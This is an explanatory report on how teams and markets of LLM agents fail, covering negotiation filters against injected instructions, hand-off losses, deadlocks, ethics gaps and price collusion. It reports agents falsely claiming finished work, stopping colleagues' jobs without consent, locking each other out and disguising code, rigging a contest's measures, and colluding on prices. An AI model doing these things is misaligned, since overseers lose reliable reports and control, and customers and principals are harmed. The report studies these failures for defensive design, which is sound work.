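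Filtering messages protects secrets that the agent needs to know. An outgoing filter can block messages that reveal the firm's limit, and an incoming filter can remove text that looks like an instruction. But simple filters block some harmless messages and miss some harmful ones. For example, a filter that blocks the number 30 would stop "payment within 30 days" but allow "we can't go past thirty".

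A stricter filter would allow only numbers in fixed fields, which would leave almost no room for an injected instruction but would also prevent the buyer's agent from mentioning the damp warehouse. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that removing free text raised the buyer's share from 42% to 51% when both agents used GPT-5-mini, but shifted the division towards the seller with Google's two stronger models. A firm that adds a strict filter should test its agent again, because the agent may bargain differently.

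Liu tried extra instructions and a guard written in code on one model, but neither substantially increased the share of episodes with the right outcome and no breach. Part of the difficulty is that a guard can stop an agent from accepting a bad offer without helping it find a better one. If the agent doesn't find one, the principal avoids a loss but still doesn't get the refund.

The most reliable protection against a ruinous price is to have ordinary code make the final check. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* recommends an automatic profit check for weaker models. A spending check would have stopped the agent from paying $900 for the iPhone. If the food firm's code rejects any carton price above 28 cents, the agent cannot commit the firm to more, whatever the printer tells it.

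But an agent that is tricked can still pay 28 cents when it could have paid 26. A profit check also depends on the firm's forecast. If the firm forecasts sales of 80 units but customers will buy only 40, the program will approve a contract that loses money.

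## How do agents misunderstand or obstruct one another?

A price limit in ordinary code keeps the food firm from overpaying, but the carton order can still go wrong after the agents settle the price. The firm's agent may pass the purchase to a packaging specialist's agent, which deals with the printer's agent, which books a carrier through another agent. Together they can fail to get the right cartons to the right warehouse on time, even though they all share that goal.

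Much of the research on such failures starts from a classification that Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It lists fourteen kinds of failure and comes with more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven multi-agent systems, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 42% of the failures concern how people specified the system, 37% arise between the agents, and 21% come from poor checking of the work. According to *LumiMAS* (2025), the failures between agents include withholding information, ignoring another agent's contribution, and restarting a conversation without its earlier contents.

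Those agents worked together for one user. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own principal, private files and passwords. The team, led by Salesforce researchers, used models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They warn that their results show which failures occur but not how common each one is.

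### A condition lost in a hand-off

Suppose the food firm's warehouse can unload lorries only in the morning, so the order says "deliver before noon". The firm's agent passes the order to the specialist's agent, which passes it to the printer's, which passes it to the carrier's, which passes it to the agent that plans the drivers' routes. That makes four hand-offs. If each agent summarises the order for the next, and each summary keeps the condition with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the route planner receives it with probability

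0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

If each agent passes on a condition correctly 19 times out of 20, the probability that it is still correct after ten hand-offs is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Each agent would look reliable in a test, yet the chain would lose the condition in about two orders out of five.

The losses add up because each agent sees only the previous summary. If every agent also reads the original order and picks out the condition 95% of the time, the route planner has at least a 95% chance of knowing it, however long the chain. If only the route planner reads the original, it misses the condition in only 2% of orders after ten hand-offs, because the chain must lose the condition (40%) and the planner must then overlook it in the original (5%). By the time the planner reads the original, though, the carrier may already have booked an afternoon slot.

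The 60% figure assumes that errors at each hand-off are independent, which is a strong assumption. Agents built on the same model may all drop the same awkwardly worded conditions. In the extreme case, the first hand-off loses 5% of the conditions and later ones lose none, so the long chain keeps 95%. But a route planner using the same model would then gain nothing by re-reading the original, because it would overlook the same 5%. A different model, or a short program that compares the delivery fields, would be a better check.

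The firm can't always send the original down the chain either. It may contain the firm's price limit, which the printer must not see, so the firm would have to send a version with only the terms the others need.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found that when agents delegated tasks, they frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened the principal's limits, including price ceilings, caps on contract renewals and approval requirements. If an agent drops "before noon" from a delivery instruction, the firm has to arrange a second delivery. Dropping "ask the finance manager first" is worse, because the next agent then acts without authority and has no way to detect it.

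### A term with two meanings, a promise nobody made

Agents can also relay a term accurately but mean different things by it, as with the "coated" board that was glossy but not damp-proof. Software is a good test of this because the finished program either works or doesn't. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Stanford and the software company SAP gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same program and could message its partner at any time. The researchers then merged the two copies and ran the tests for both features. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent that added both features itself.

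Letting the agents talk reduced clashes between their edits but made no significant difference to whether they succeeded. In one case, two agents agreed which lines each would change but never discussed what values their code should use. Their changes merged without conflict, but the program failed.

The researchers read 50 of the failed runs closely and attributed 32% of them to commitments that an agent did not keep. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at certain lines and later reported that it had, but the check wasn't there. Its partner couldn't see the first agent's copy and had relied on the claim. In another run, an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no reply, so each agent continued on its own assumption about what they were doing.

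The equivalent between firms is an approval that exists only in a message. In a contract negotiation run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a specialist agent reported "Approved and filed", but the lead agent found no approval on record. Both research teams suggest a similar remedy, attaching something the other side can check. The printer's agent would send the exact terms it is about to file, rather than just "the terms are agreed", and the food firm's agent would compare them with its own.

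### Two agents on the same job

The most common cause in those 50 runs, at 42%, was that one agent clearly said what it was doing and the other acted as if it hadn't. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which one agent warns its partner that adding a section of code that includes the first agent's work will create a conflict. The partner replies that it will add the complete section, and then adds it.

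Such collisions aren't inevitable when work is divided. In the version of the study presented at an October conference, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents under the same constraints solved only three out of ten.

Another problem is that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices. In an early trial for Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their separate versions of the code the same name. This tendency can help competing agents settle on the same price, but it wastes effort when agents work as a team.

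In its main experiments, Anthropic had larger groups of agents work on two very different projects. In one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. Each had its own virtual computer, the same instructions and access to a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and real. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, the pieces of text a model produces. Agents that worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws while generating 6.5 million tokens.

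The group's lead over the solitary agents is smaller than it looks. About half of the flaws the group found were in places the solitary agents hadn't been told to search, and where both searched, the cost per flaw was similar. But the two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so a firm that could afford both would learn more by using both than by using either alone.

In the other project, groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game playable in a web browser. Some groups had to form their own teams, some had a list of teams to form, and some took assignments from an agent that Anthropic had named chief executive. All the games were bad. Agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often changed the same files in incompatible ways and then abandoned the changes. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mostly by sticking to their own files. Only agents using Sonnet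 5 both shared files and got most of their changes into the finished program.

Anthropic concludes that agents use one another well as tools but struggle to treat one another as peers. An agent can send another a defined request and use the result, much as it would use a search engine. It does worse with a long-lived colleague that has its own goals and isn't clearly above or below it in rank. The two projects fit this description, but they also differ in how much the agents' tasks depend on one another. A missed flaw doesn't affect the other agents' searches, while a badly written combat system can break the whole game. Appointing a chief executive gave the agents a clear hierarchy but made little difference, which suggests that the dependence between tasks mattered at least as much as the lack of rank.

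For the food firm, asking fifty printers for quotes is like the search for flaws. Launching a new cereal is more like the game, because a change to the recipe affects the allergen list, the artwork, the box size and the delivery date.

### Agents that wait, and agents that don't

Suppose the printer's agent won't reserve board until the food firm approves the artwork, while the firm's agent won't approve the artwork until the printer confirms the board. Under A2A, the protocol for requests between agents, both tasks may show the state "working", though neither will ever finish. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that current systems can't distinguish a request that is still in progress from a deadlock. Some of their agents kept asking peers for information after hearing that it was unavailable, and in one setting whole teams got stuck in such loops and never submitted anything.

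Lead agents routinely made the opposite mistake of submitting the final document while colleagues were still working on their answers, and did so more often in larger teams. Many never asked other agents for information. An agent could look up available colleagues in a directory, but it usually contacted them only if its instructions said that someone else held the missing documents. One lead agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided" even though another agent in the directory had it.

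Agents in larger groups are more likely to wait and never act. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated teams of 4 to 16 researchers who shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Each researcher had an agent, and the agents could message one another. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four took at least one action, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. With the strongest GPT-5.6 model, the share fell from 82% to 25%.

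Some agents that did act overrode the others. Those using GPT-5.6 models or Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max stopped or shrank a colleague's job without consent four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored better overall, presumably because an agent was finally setting priorities, though a researcher whose job was stopped would probably object.

A deadline with a fixed consequence is a simple protection against deadlock. The firm could tell its agent to escalate to the buyer if the printer hasn't confirmed the board by Friday noon. This works only if the agent is still running. In a simulated clinic, Paliskara and colleagues' software shut down any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. In one set of runs with a smaller GPT-5.6 model, at least 63 urgent patients called back to an agent that had been shut down, and none got an appointment in time.

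### Facts that nobody checks

A guess can end up recorded as fact after several agents pass it on. The printer's agent says the board is probably safe for food, the specialist's agent reports that the printer has confirmed it, and the food firm's agent records it as certified. No agent has lied, but the firm's records now show a certification that nobody issued.

In all their runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no agent that went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent accepted quotations from websites and wrote "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of them. Agents also accepted false reports of failure. When an agent whose usual browser was switched off said it had no access to the web, although it could have fetched pages another way, the other agents stopped trying. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent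 Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in a forecasting task, where later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier agents had any substance.

An agent can notice a contradiction and still do nothing about it. A seller told one shopping agent that an item would be back in stock in 18 days. The agent saw a warehouse list that showed units available, but still gave up on the purchase.

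Anthropic tested this ability by having an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that any scout might lie. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar from contradictions between them. As the rate of lying increased, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

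A second test required agents to trust another agent that disagreed with the rest of the group. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The shared facts favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts that the others lacked, and these together favoured the right one. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

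Telling agents to be more suspicious would help in the case of the lying scout but do harm in the case of the lone dissenter. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training has already made models too wary of claims they can't verify, which would explain why an agent ignores its partner's plans. But the unchecked quotations and the false report about web access suggest too much trust. Perhaps neither describes the problem well, and agents often just fail to connect what they have heard with what they are about to do. In any case, a claim that comes with evidence is easier to handle, because the agent has less need to decide how far to trust the sender.

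### A duty that no agent treats as its own

When one agent lays out a cereal box, another compares prices and a third books the lorry, checking the allergen list may not be anyone's job. The box can then go to print with the wrong list even if each agent does its own part well.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues studied what happens to ethical duties in such a group in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026). The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, compared groups of agents with single agents on 12 simulated tasks in which the more profitable solution was more harmful. In ten tasks, the group was a consultancy whose agents had titles such as research director or web search intern, exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client. In the other two, a team of programming agents built a news recommender or a policy for deciding which hospital patients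 to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

A model graded the consultancy's proposals twice, once as business plans and once against the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. The programming tasks used direct measures. The recommender gained business points for views and lost ethics points for misinformation. The hospital policy gained business points for cutting costs and lost ethics points for missing cases of sepsis.

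Groups of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics. On a task about making a bank's loans more profitable, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the group scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics, on scales from 0 to 1 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged*, 2026).

When a single agent got a perfect ethics score but produced almost no business value, it had usually refused the task or proposed something else. Part of the ethics gap between single agents and groups therefore exists only because groups refuse less often. But when the researchers removed all refusals, more than three-quarters of the gap remained. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from groups also found the groups' proposals less ethical, by 0.38 to 0.72.

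Judging by the records, the duty may have been lost partly because the agent that divided up the work often left the ethical limits out of its instructions. An agent asked only for financial projections rarely considered who would be harmed. Agents with broader roles did object, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a colleague's plan to promote as much misinformation as possible, even though it had written a more balanced version itself.

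Adding a simple form of review did not close the gap. Reviewing agents tended to run the existing tests and approve whatever passed. A reviewer can do harm if the other agents then stop checking their own work. The food firm would do better to give one agent the task of comparing the allergen list with the current recipe, and to have the printing software reject any order without that comparison.

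### Incompatible orders

The agents described so far have had compatible goals. But within a firm, the finance department may tell its agent to halve the carton order to save cash while the production department tells another to double it. If neither agent has been told about the other, each will keep resetting the order without being able to detect why it keeps changing.

Anthropic built an experiment around this kind of conflict after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Three copies of one model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, but did not know about one another. They had four hours and enough control over the shared computer to lock one another out. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

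With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid one another's work, cut off one another's access and disguised their own programs to protect them. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent shutting out the others or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which the agents recognised that they had conflicting orders. They often cleaned up the damage and asked for a person to decide. Some truces came only after one agent had won by force and let the others back in.

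Even when agents agree to stop obstructing one another, a principal can still end up with nothing. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see which version of the program ran best. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers then gave up the tasks their users had set them, though no user had approved the contest. If the agents for finance and production settled the carton order this way, the firm would have a decision that neither department had made.

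The agents in the experiment had an unusual amount of power, and a firm can limit the damage by giving its own agents less. An agent that can propose a change to an order but can't delete someone else's has to raise the conflict with a person.

### Would better models solve this?

Cemri and colleagues thought not. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* quotes, they wrote that even an organisation of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if its structure is flawed. Their evidence came from older models, and some newer results look considerably better:

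| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups' ethics shortfall, consultancy (Shen and colleagues) | Opus 4.1: 0.48 | Opus 4.5: 0.05 |
| Groups' ethics shortfall, news recommender (Shen and colleagues) | Opus 4.1: 0.14 | Opus 4.5: 0.14 |
| Three agents with incompatible orders (Anthropic) | Opus 4.6: mostly force or no settlement | Mythos 5: 98% truces |

Such gains may not occur on every task. On the news recommender task, Opus 4.5 behaved more ethically than Opus 4.1, but single agents and groups improved by the same amount, so the gap between them did not change. The gap also depends on which company made the model. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with GPT-4.1, whose single agents already had low ethics scores.

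Progress is also less clear when each agent serves a different person. In the shared computing budget task, teams using Opus 5, a newer model than any in the table, achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64%. Agents still have some difficulty even when they share a goal. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests how agents plan physical tasks together, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, although the strongest models held up better.

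A stronger model may have less need for a team. In *TeamBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 percentage points from working in a team with separate roles, but the stronger Opus 4.7 gained only 2. A firm with access to the best model might avoid most of these failures by giving the whole job to one agent, but it can't do that when another firm, such as a printing company, is responsible for half the job.

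### Would a coordinator?

Inside a firm, a central agent often helps. A single agent serving everyone beat a team of separate agents in all four of Paliskara and colleagues' settings, which also included group bookings and a queue of software changes. The firm can also keep the separate agents and add a leader. In the computing experiment, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent when they had a leader told to rank jobs by value, but teams of sixteen did not. The researchers take this as a sign that the leaderless teams had no agent responsible for setting priorities.

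But naming a leader doesn't guarantee that it leads well. Anthropic's chief executives didn't save the fantasy game, and in Shen and colleagues' consultancy, hierarchies scored slightly lower than other structures on both business and ethics. Cemri and colleagues tried clearer roles and better central direction in an early version of their study, but *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that these were not enough.

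Shared rules sometimes help a team of agents more than a coordinator does. In the simulated clinic, every patient had an agent, the calendar was full, and an urgent patient could get in only if an agent moved someone's routine appointment. Teams using Opus 5 found a slot for the urgent patient and rebooked the other one 70.5% of the time. Many of the agents that failed had all the facts they needed but booked a later day anyway. When every agent was told not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from any caller, and to book before ending the call, the success rate rose to 95.3%. A single coordinator without those instructions succeeded 84.3% of the time.

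Rules work better still when software enforces them. In *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), teams of programming agents wrote rules from their own mistakes, such as a requirement to review any change that affects other parts of a program. New agents working on a different program passed 25.4% of the tests without the rules, 34.6% when they could read them, and 41.2% when the software also enforced them. The researchers also tried their system on Khatua and colleagues' paired programming tasks, but excluded 183 of the 652 as faulty, which casts some doubt on the earlier scores on those tasks. In a comparison on 47 tasks, pairs using the system solved 28 and a single agent with the same model solved 26. The two-task lead could easily be chance, but ordinary pairs had done worse than a single agent.

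Between firms, enforcement is probably more useful than a central agent, which is hard to arrange. A central agent would need to know both firms' price limits, and each firm would worry about whose interests it served. The firms could more easily agree on a program that compares their records and blocks the order until the records match. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, agents' claims were properly checked only where the rules of the exchange required it.

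A program like that catches problems only in the things it compares. In one of those runs, a supplier and a customer settled a dispute over a service failure for $24,000. Their records matched and the settlement passed all ten checks, but the supplier's agent had revealed the confidential cause of the failure to the customer during the talks.

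## What can go wrong across a whole market of agents?

A market can work badly even if every agent in it follows its instructions, keeps its principal's secrets and passes on every condition intact. This is because a habit that does little harm in one agent can do a lot when thousands share it. For example, an agent that takes the first decent offer saves its principal time, but if all agents do this, sellers gain more by answering quickly than by lowering their prices.

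### The first offer wins

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) looked for effects like this in a simulated market. Most of them work at Microsoft, and one is Rothschild, who expects agents to weaken platforms by talking directly to each other. In the larger version of the market, 100 customers and 300 businesses each had an agent. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent had to find out which restaurants could meet the request and at what price. It could search, ask restaurants questions, receive proposals and pay.

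The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

customer's gain = value × fit − price

The value is twice the average price of the items she wants. The fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If flautas cost $11 on average, the right meal is worth $22 to her. She gains $12 if she buys it for $10, but loses $9 if she buys a $9 meal at a restaurant without the live music she wanted. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all purchases. The measure is harsh, since most people would get something out of a meal without music.

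When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible welfare. Agents did worse when they had to write their own searches. The commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, still did better than always buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

As the list of results grew from 3 businesses to 100, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft reports the last of these as a drop from 1,800 units to 600. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what the model can do. But an agent could have ignored everything after the third result, so the extra options must have done harm. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses did not lead to better choices.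 The researchers suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter the text a model has to keep track of and produce poor early proposals, which the agents then accept.

The agents chose whichever proposal arrived first 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. But the effect was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%, a 4.5-fold advantage.

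An agent that takes the first offer loses out only if some offers are better than others. Suppose three suitable restaurants charge $10, $11 and $12 and reply in random order. The agent pays $11 on average, $1 more than if it had compared all three. The loss can grow to $2 if the $12 restaurant buys a faster computer so that it always replies first. The $10 restaurant then gains no orders by charging less.

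No one seems to have published a repeat of this test on the models of 2026. The nearest evidence is *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), in which 28 models chose between New York hotels listed in different orders. Five small models picked the first hotel at least 88% of the time, whatever it offered, while most of the others, including GPT-5.4, weighed price and quality. But those models saw every option at once, and a model that ignores list order may still not wait for a second offer. In the Microsoft market, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 paid little attention to the order of search results but still accepted the first proposal. List order also still matters, since *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) finds a strong bias towards earlier options in shopping agents.

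People could correct some of this by shopping around themselves, but *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026) warns that they may not, because a recommendation that looks good makes them less inclined to look further.

A marketplace can remove the reward for speed by holding all offers until a fixed time and then passing them on together, in random order. But an agent that always takes the first offer listed would then pick a restaurant at random and pay $11 on average. To get the $10 meal, the agent needs to compare the offers or use ordinary code that drops any offer that doesn't meet the requirements and sorts the rest by price.

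### Thirty thousand requests for a hundred orders

Suppose 100 food firms each need one batch of cartons, and 300 printers could make them. If every firm asks every printer for a quote, the printers receive 30,000 requests for at most 100 orders. A human buyer would stop long before the 300th printer because each request takes time, but an agent has little reason to stop.

Say that quotes are equally likely to be anywhere from 24 to 30 cents a carton. The lowest of *n* quotes is then, on average,

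24 + 6 / (*n* + 1) cents

A firm can expect to pay 26 cents a carton with two quotes and 25 cents with five. The 300th quote saves only about 7 cents on the whole order of 100,000 cartons. That is still more than a message costs, so an agent looking for the best price for its principal will request that quote too.

Now suppose each printer can prepare only five quotes a day and picks at random which requests to answer, so the printers together can send 1,500 a day. The firms spread their requests evenly among them.

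| What the firms do | Requests | Share answered | Quotes received |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ask 15 printers | 1,500 | 100% | 15 each |
| One asks 300, the rest ask 15 | 1,785 | 84% | 252 for that firm, about 13 for each other firm |
| One asks 15, the rest ask 300 | 29,715 | 5% | Fewer than 1 for that firm, about 15 for each other firm |
| All ask 300 printers | 30,000 | 5% | 15 each |

Each firm gets more quotes by asking every printer, whatever the other firms do. But when all the firms do this, each ends up with 15 quotes, the same number it got when they each asked only 15 printers. They are also worse off, because a firm that asks 15 printers can choose the ones best suited to the job, while a firm that asks 300 hears back from a random 15, some of which may never have printed for food.

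Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* reports a simulation of this problem, in which customers look for contractors. AI helped at first, as language models worked out what customers wanted from a few paragraphs of free text better than a standard form could. Most of the benefit came from reading the text rather than from asking follow-up questions. But when every customer had an agent, the number of requests rose fivefold, the share that got a reply fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare dropped by 88%. If those figures share a baseline, the total number of replies also fell, from 48 per 100 requests to 10 per 500, whereas the printers in the table kept answering five requests a day.

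The essay tested two changes to the rules. The first was central matching, in which the platform draws up a shortlist so that customers don't message one contractor after another. In a small market, this worked better than having customers search when each message took up enough attention. The second let customers show through prices how much they wanted a contractor, and the market recovered most of the welfare it had lost to congestion. Prices help because buyers and sellers no longer have to learn about each other one pair at a time. With 100 buyers and 300 sellers, there are 30,000 pairs but only 400 participants who need to look at a price. The experiment was informal, and the size of the loss depends on how much attention each message is assumed to take, so the 88% shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

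Anthropic saw a more extreme version when its agents shared a computer system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but says the result depends on the agents' instructions and how cooperative the model tends to be.

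A marketplace could also charge for each request or cap the number of requests. The essay tested neither, but the carton example shows how they would work. If the firm must pay the $2 it costs a printer to prepare a quote, its agent stops after 54 requests, because the next quote would save less than $2. A cap of 15 would produce the first row of the table. The cap is simpler, but it sets the same limit for a firm that needs a million cartons as for one that needs a thousand, while a fee lets the larger firm request more quotes. A firm can also get around a cap by sending several agents under different names, so the marketplace would have to check whom each agent represents.

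### High prices without an agreement

When competition authorities investigate collusion, they usually look for an agreement, such as a secret deal between rivals to fix a price. Sellers can also keep prices high without talking to each other, which economists call tacit collusion.

Suppose two printers each make cartons for 24 cents and sell them for 29. Each has one regular customer who orders 100,000 cartons a month, so each earns $5,000 a month. If the first printer cuts its price to 28 cents, it wins the other's customer and earns $8,000 that month. The second printer then drops to 25 cents, the first has to follow, and each earns $1,000 a month. The cut gains the first printer $3,000 once, then costs it $4,000 every month the price war lasts. If each printer expects the other to respond this way, both keep their prices at 29 cents, and customers pay 4 cents more per carton than they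 would if the printers competed down to 25.

This works only if both printers care about later months and can see each other's prices. Simple pricing programs can learn to behave this way by trial and error, but only after long and costly training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) showed that agents built on language models can do it without that training. In each run, two agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. They had instructions to maximise long-term profit and could see all past prices but not how demand worked. The instructions didn't mention cooperating or avoiding price wars, and the agents couldn't send each other messages. They quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level.

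Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Both led to high prices, but profits under the first version came close to a monopolist's.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound a run and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set a substantially higher price, so reasoning about avoiding price wars was part of the cause, as it is for the two printers. The high prices also appeared with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than the ones the researchers started with.

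In 2026, Anthropic ran a similar game with between three and eight agents, which all bought the product at the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without the channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching alone doesn't prove it, because sellers with identical costs also end up at the same price when they compete hard. That price would be close to cost, and Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were. It also doesn't name the model or say how many times it ran the game.

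Other experiments suggest that tacit collusion is easier to disrupt than these results imply. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers in a market of agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that values only immediate profit | 10% |
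| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one using a larger model than the other | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The second and third rows fit the story of the two printers. A seller that seeks only this month's profit will undercut its rival, and one that can't see its rival's prices can't tell a price cut from a month of weak demand. The number of sellers also matters, though prices rose before they fell as more sellers were added. When the models differed in size, the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed, so customers did not benefit.

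Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether sellers using models from different companies would coordinate. The markets had four sellers, and the models were the cheapest from each of four companies. When all four sellers used the same model, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring with Claude Haiku 4.5, 72% with Google's Gemini model, and 24% with DeepSeek's. With OpenAI's GPT-5-nano they captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away.

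Mixing models made no significant difference to collusion on average. Only a market with one seller using each company's model was clearly less collusive than the average market where all four sellers used the same model. Adding Gemini to a market tended to make it more collusive. Gemini opened with the highest price, and the others priced a few cents below it and took more of the profit. A regulator who penalized the seller that raised the price would therefore punish Gemini, which gained the least of the three models that colluded.

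All these markets are simulations, but some evidence comes from real markets with older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted such software, but not when only one did. An authority could use this pattern to monitor markets by tracking sellers' margins and recording when each seller hands pricing to an agent. A rise that begins once the last rival has switched deserves a closer look, even if nobody finds a message between them.

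Telling agents not to collude is a weaker safeguard. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction, but in an experiment that Lee describes, a ban in the instructions did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did.

Changing what the agents see may do more. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that, in a simulated market, a package that included such changes raised customers' gain from 33.7 to 66.1 per round, close to the 71.5 that competition would give. A food firm can use the same idea by asking for sealed quotes and never telling one printer what another charged, since a printer can't punish a price cut it doesn't see.

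### When every agent makes the same mistake

Many of the mistakes people make in markets cancel out, but Hadfield and Koh point out that this depends on the mistakes being independent. If many agents run on the same model and misjudge something in the same way, their errors add up and distort prices.

Suppose 100 food firms each need 100,000 cartons, or 10 million in total, and each leaves the forecast to an agent that is typically off by 10,000. If the errors are independent, some firms order too many and others too few, so the total is typically off by only 100,000 cartons, or 1%. If every agent makes the same error, the total is off by a million, or 10%. If they all forecast too high, the price of cardboard rises for everyone and unused cartons fill the warehouses.

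Most real cases will fall somewhere in between. If each forecast has a typical error of *s* and any two errors have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the typical error of the average of *n* forecasts is

*s* × √( *r* + (1 − *r*) / *n* )

If the firms' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the total for 100 firms is typically off by 5.5%, which is much closer to the worst case than 0.3 might suggest. With 10,000 firms, the total would still typically be off by 5.5%, whereas independent errors would shrink to 0.1% of the total.

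Agents built on the same model behave alike. When Anthropic asked a group of its agents to each build something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In a repeated game where players gain by cooperating, the agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which ruined everyone's score. Anthropic expects more variety in real markets, where agents will have different histories and come from different companies, but still much less than among people.

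Agents that share a preference can shift a market just as agents that share a mistake can. Kireyev found that, given identical hotel choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini at $393. Even within one model family, GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 for an extra point in the review score, while the smallest model would pay about $500. If most travellers in a city used that smallest model, hotels would have a strong reason to spend on whatever raises review scores and little reason to cut prices, even if the travellers themselves didn't care that much about reviews.

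Using a variety of models helps by lowering the correlation in the formula, but it can't remove a bias that the models share. Of the 23 models that properly weighed the hotels, 7 favoured each of the five big chains over an independent hotel, even after allowing for price, quality and neighbourhood. A market that mixed those seven would still put independent hotels at a disadvantage. Changing suppliers doesn't guarantee variety either, because models from different companies were no less alike in their brand preferences than models from the same company.

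### Who decides which agents a market gets?

When a firm adds variety by using a less popular model, most of the benefit goes to others. A food firm that switches to such a model makes the total forecast slightly more accurate, but it bears the whole loss if the model bargains worse. Each firm will therefore probably choose the model that works best for itself.

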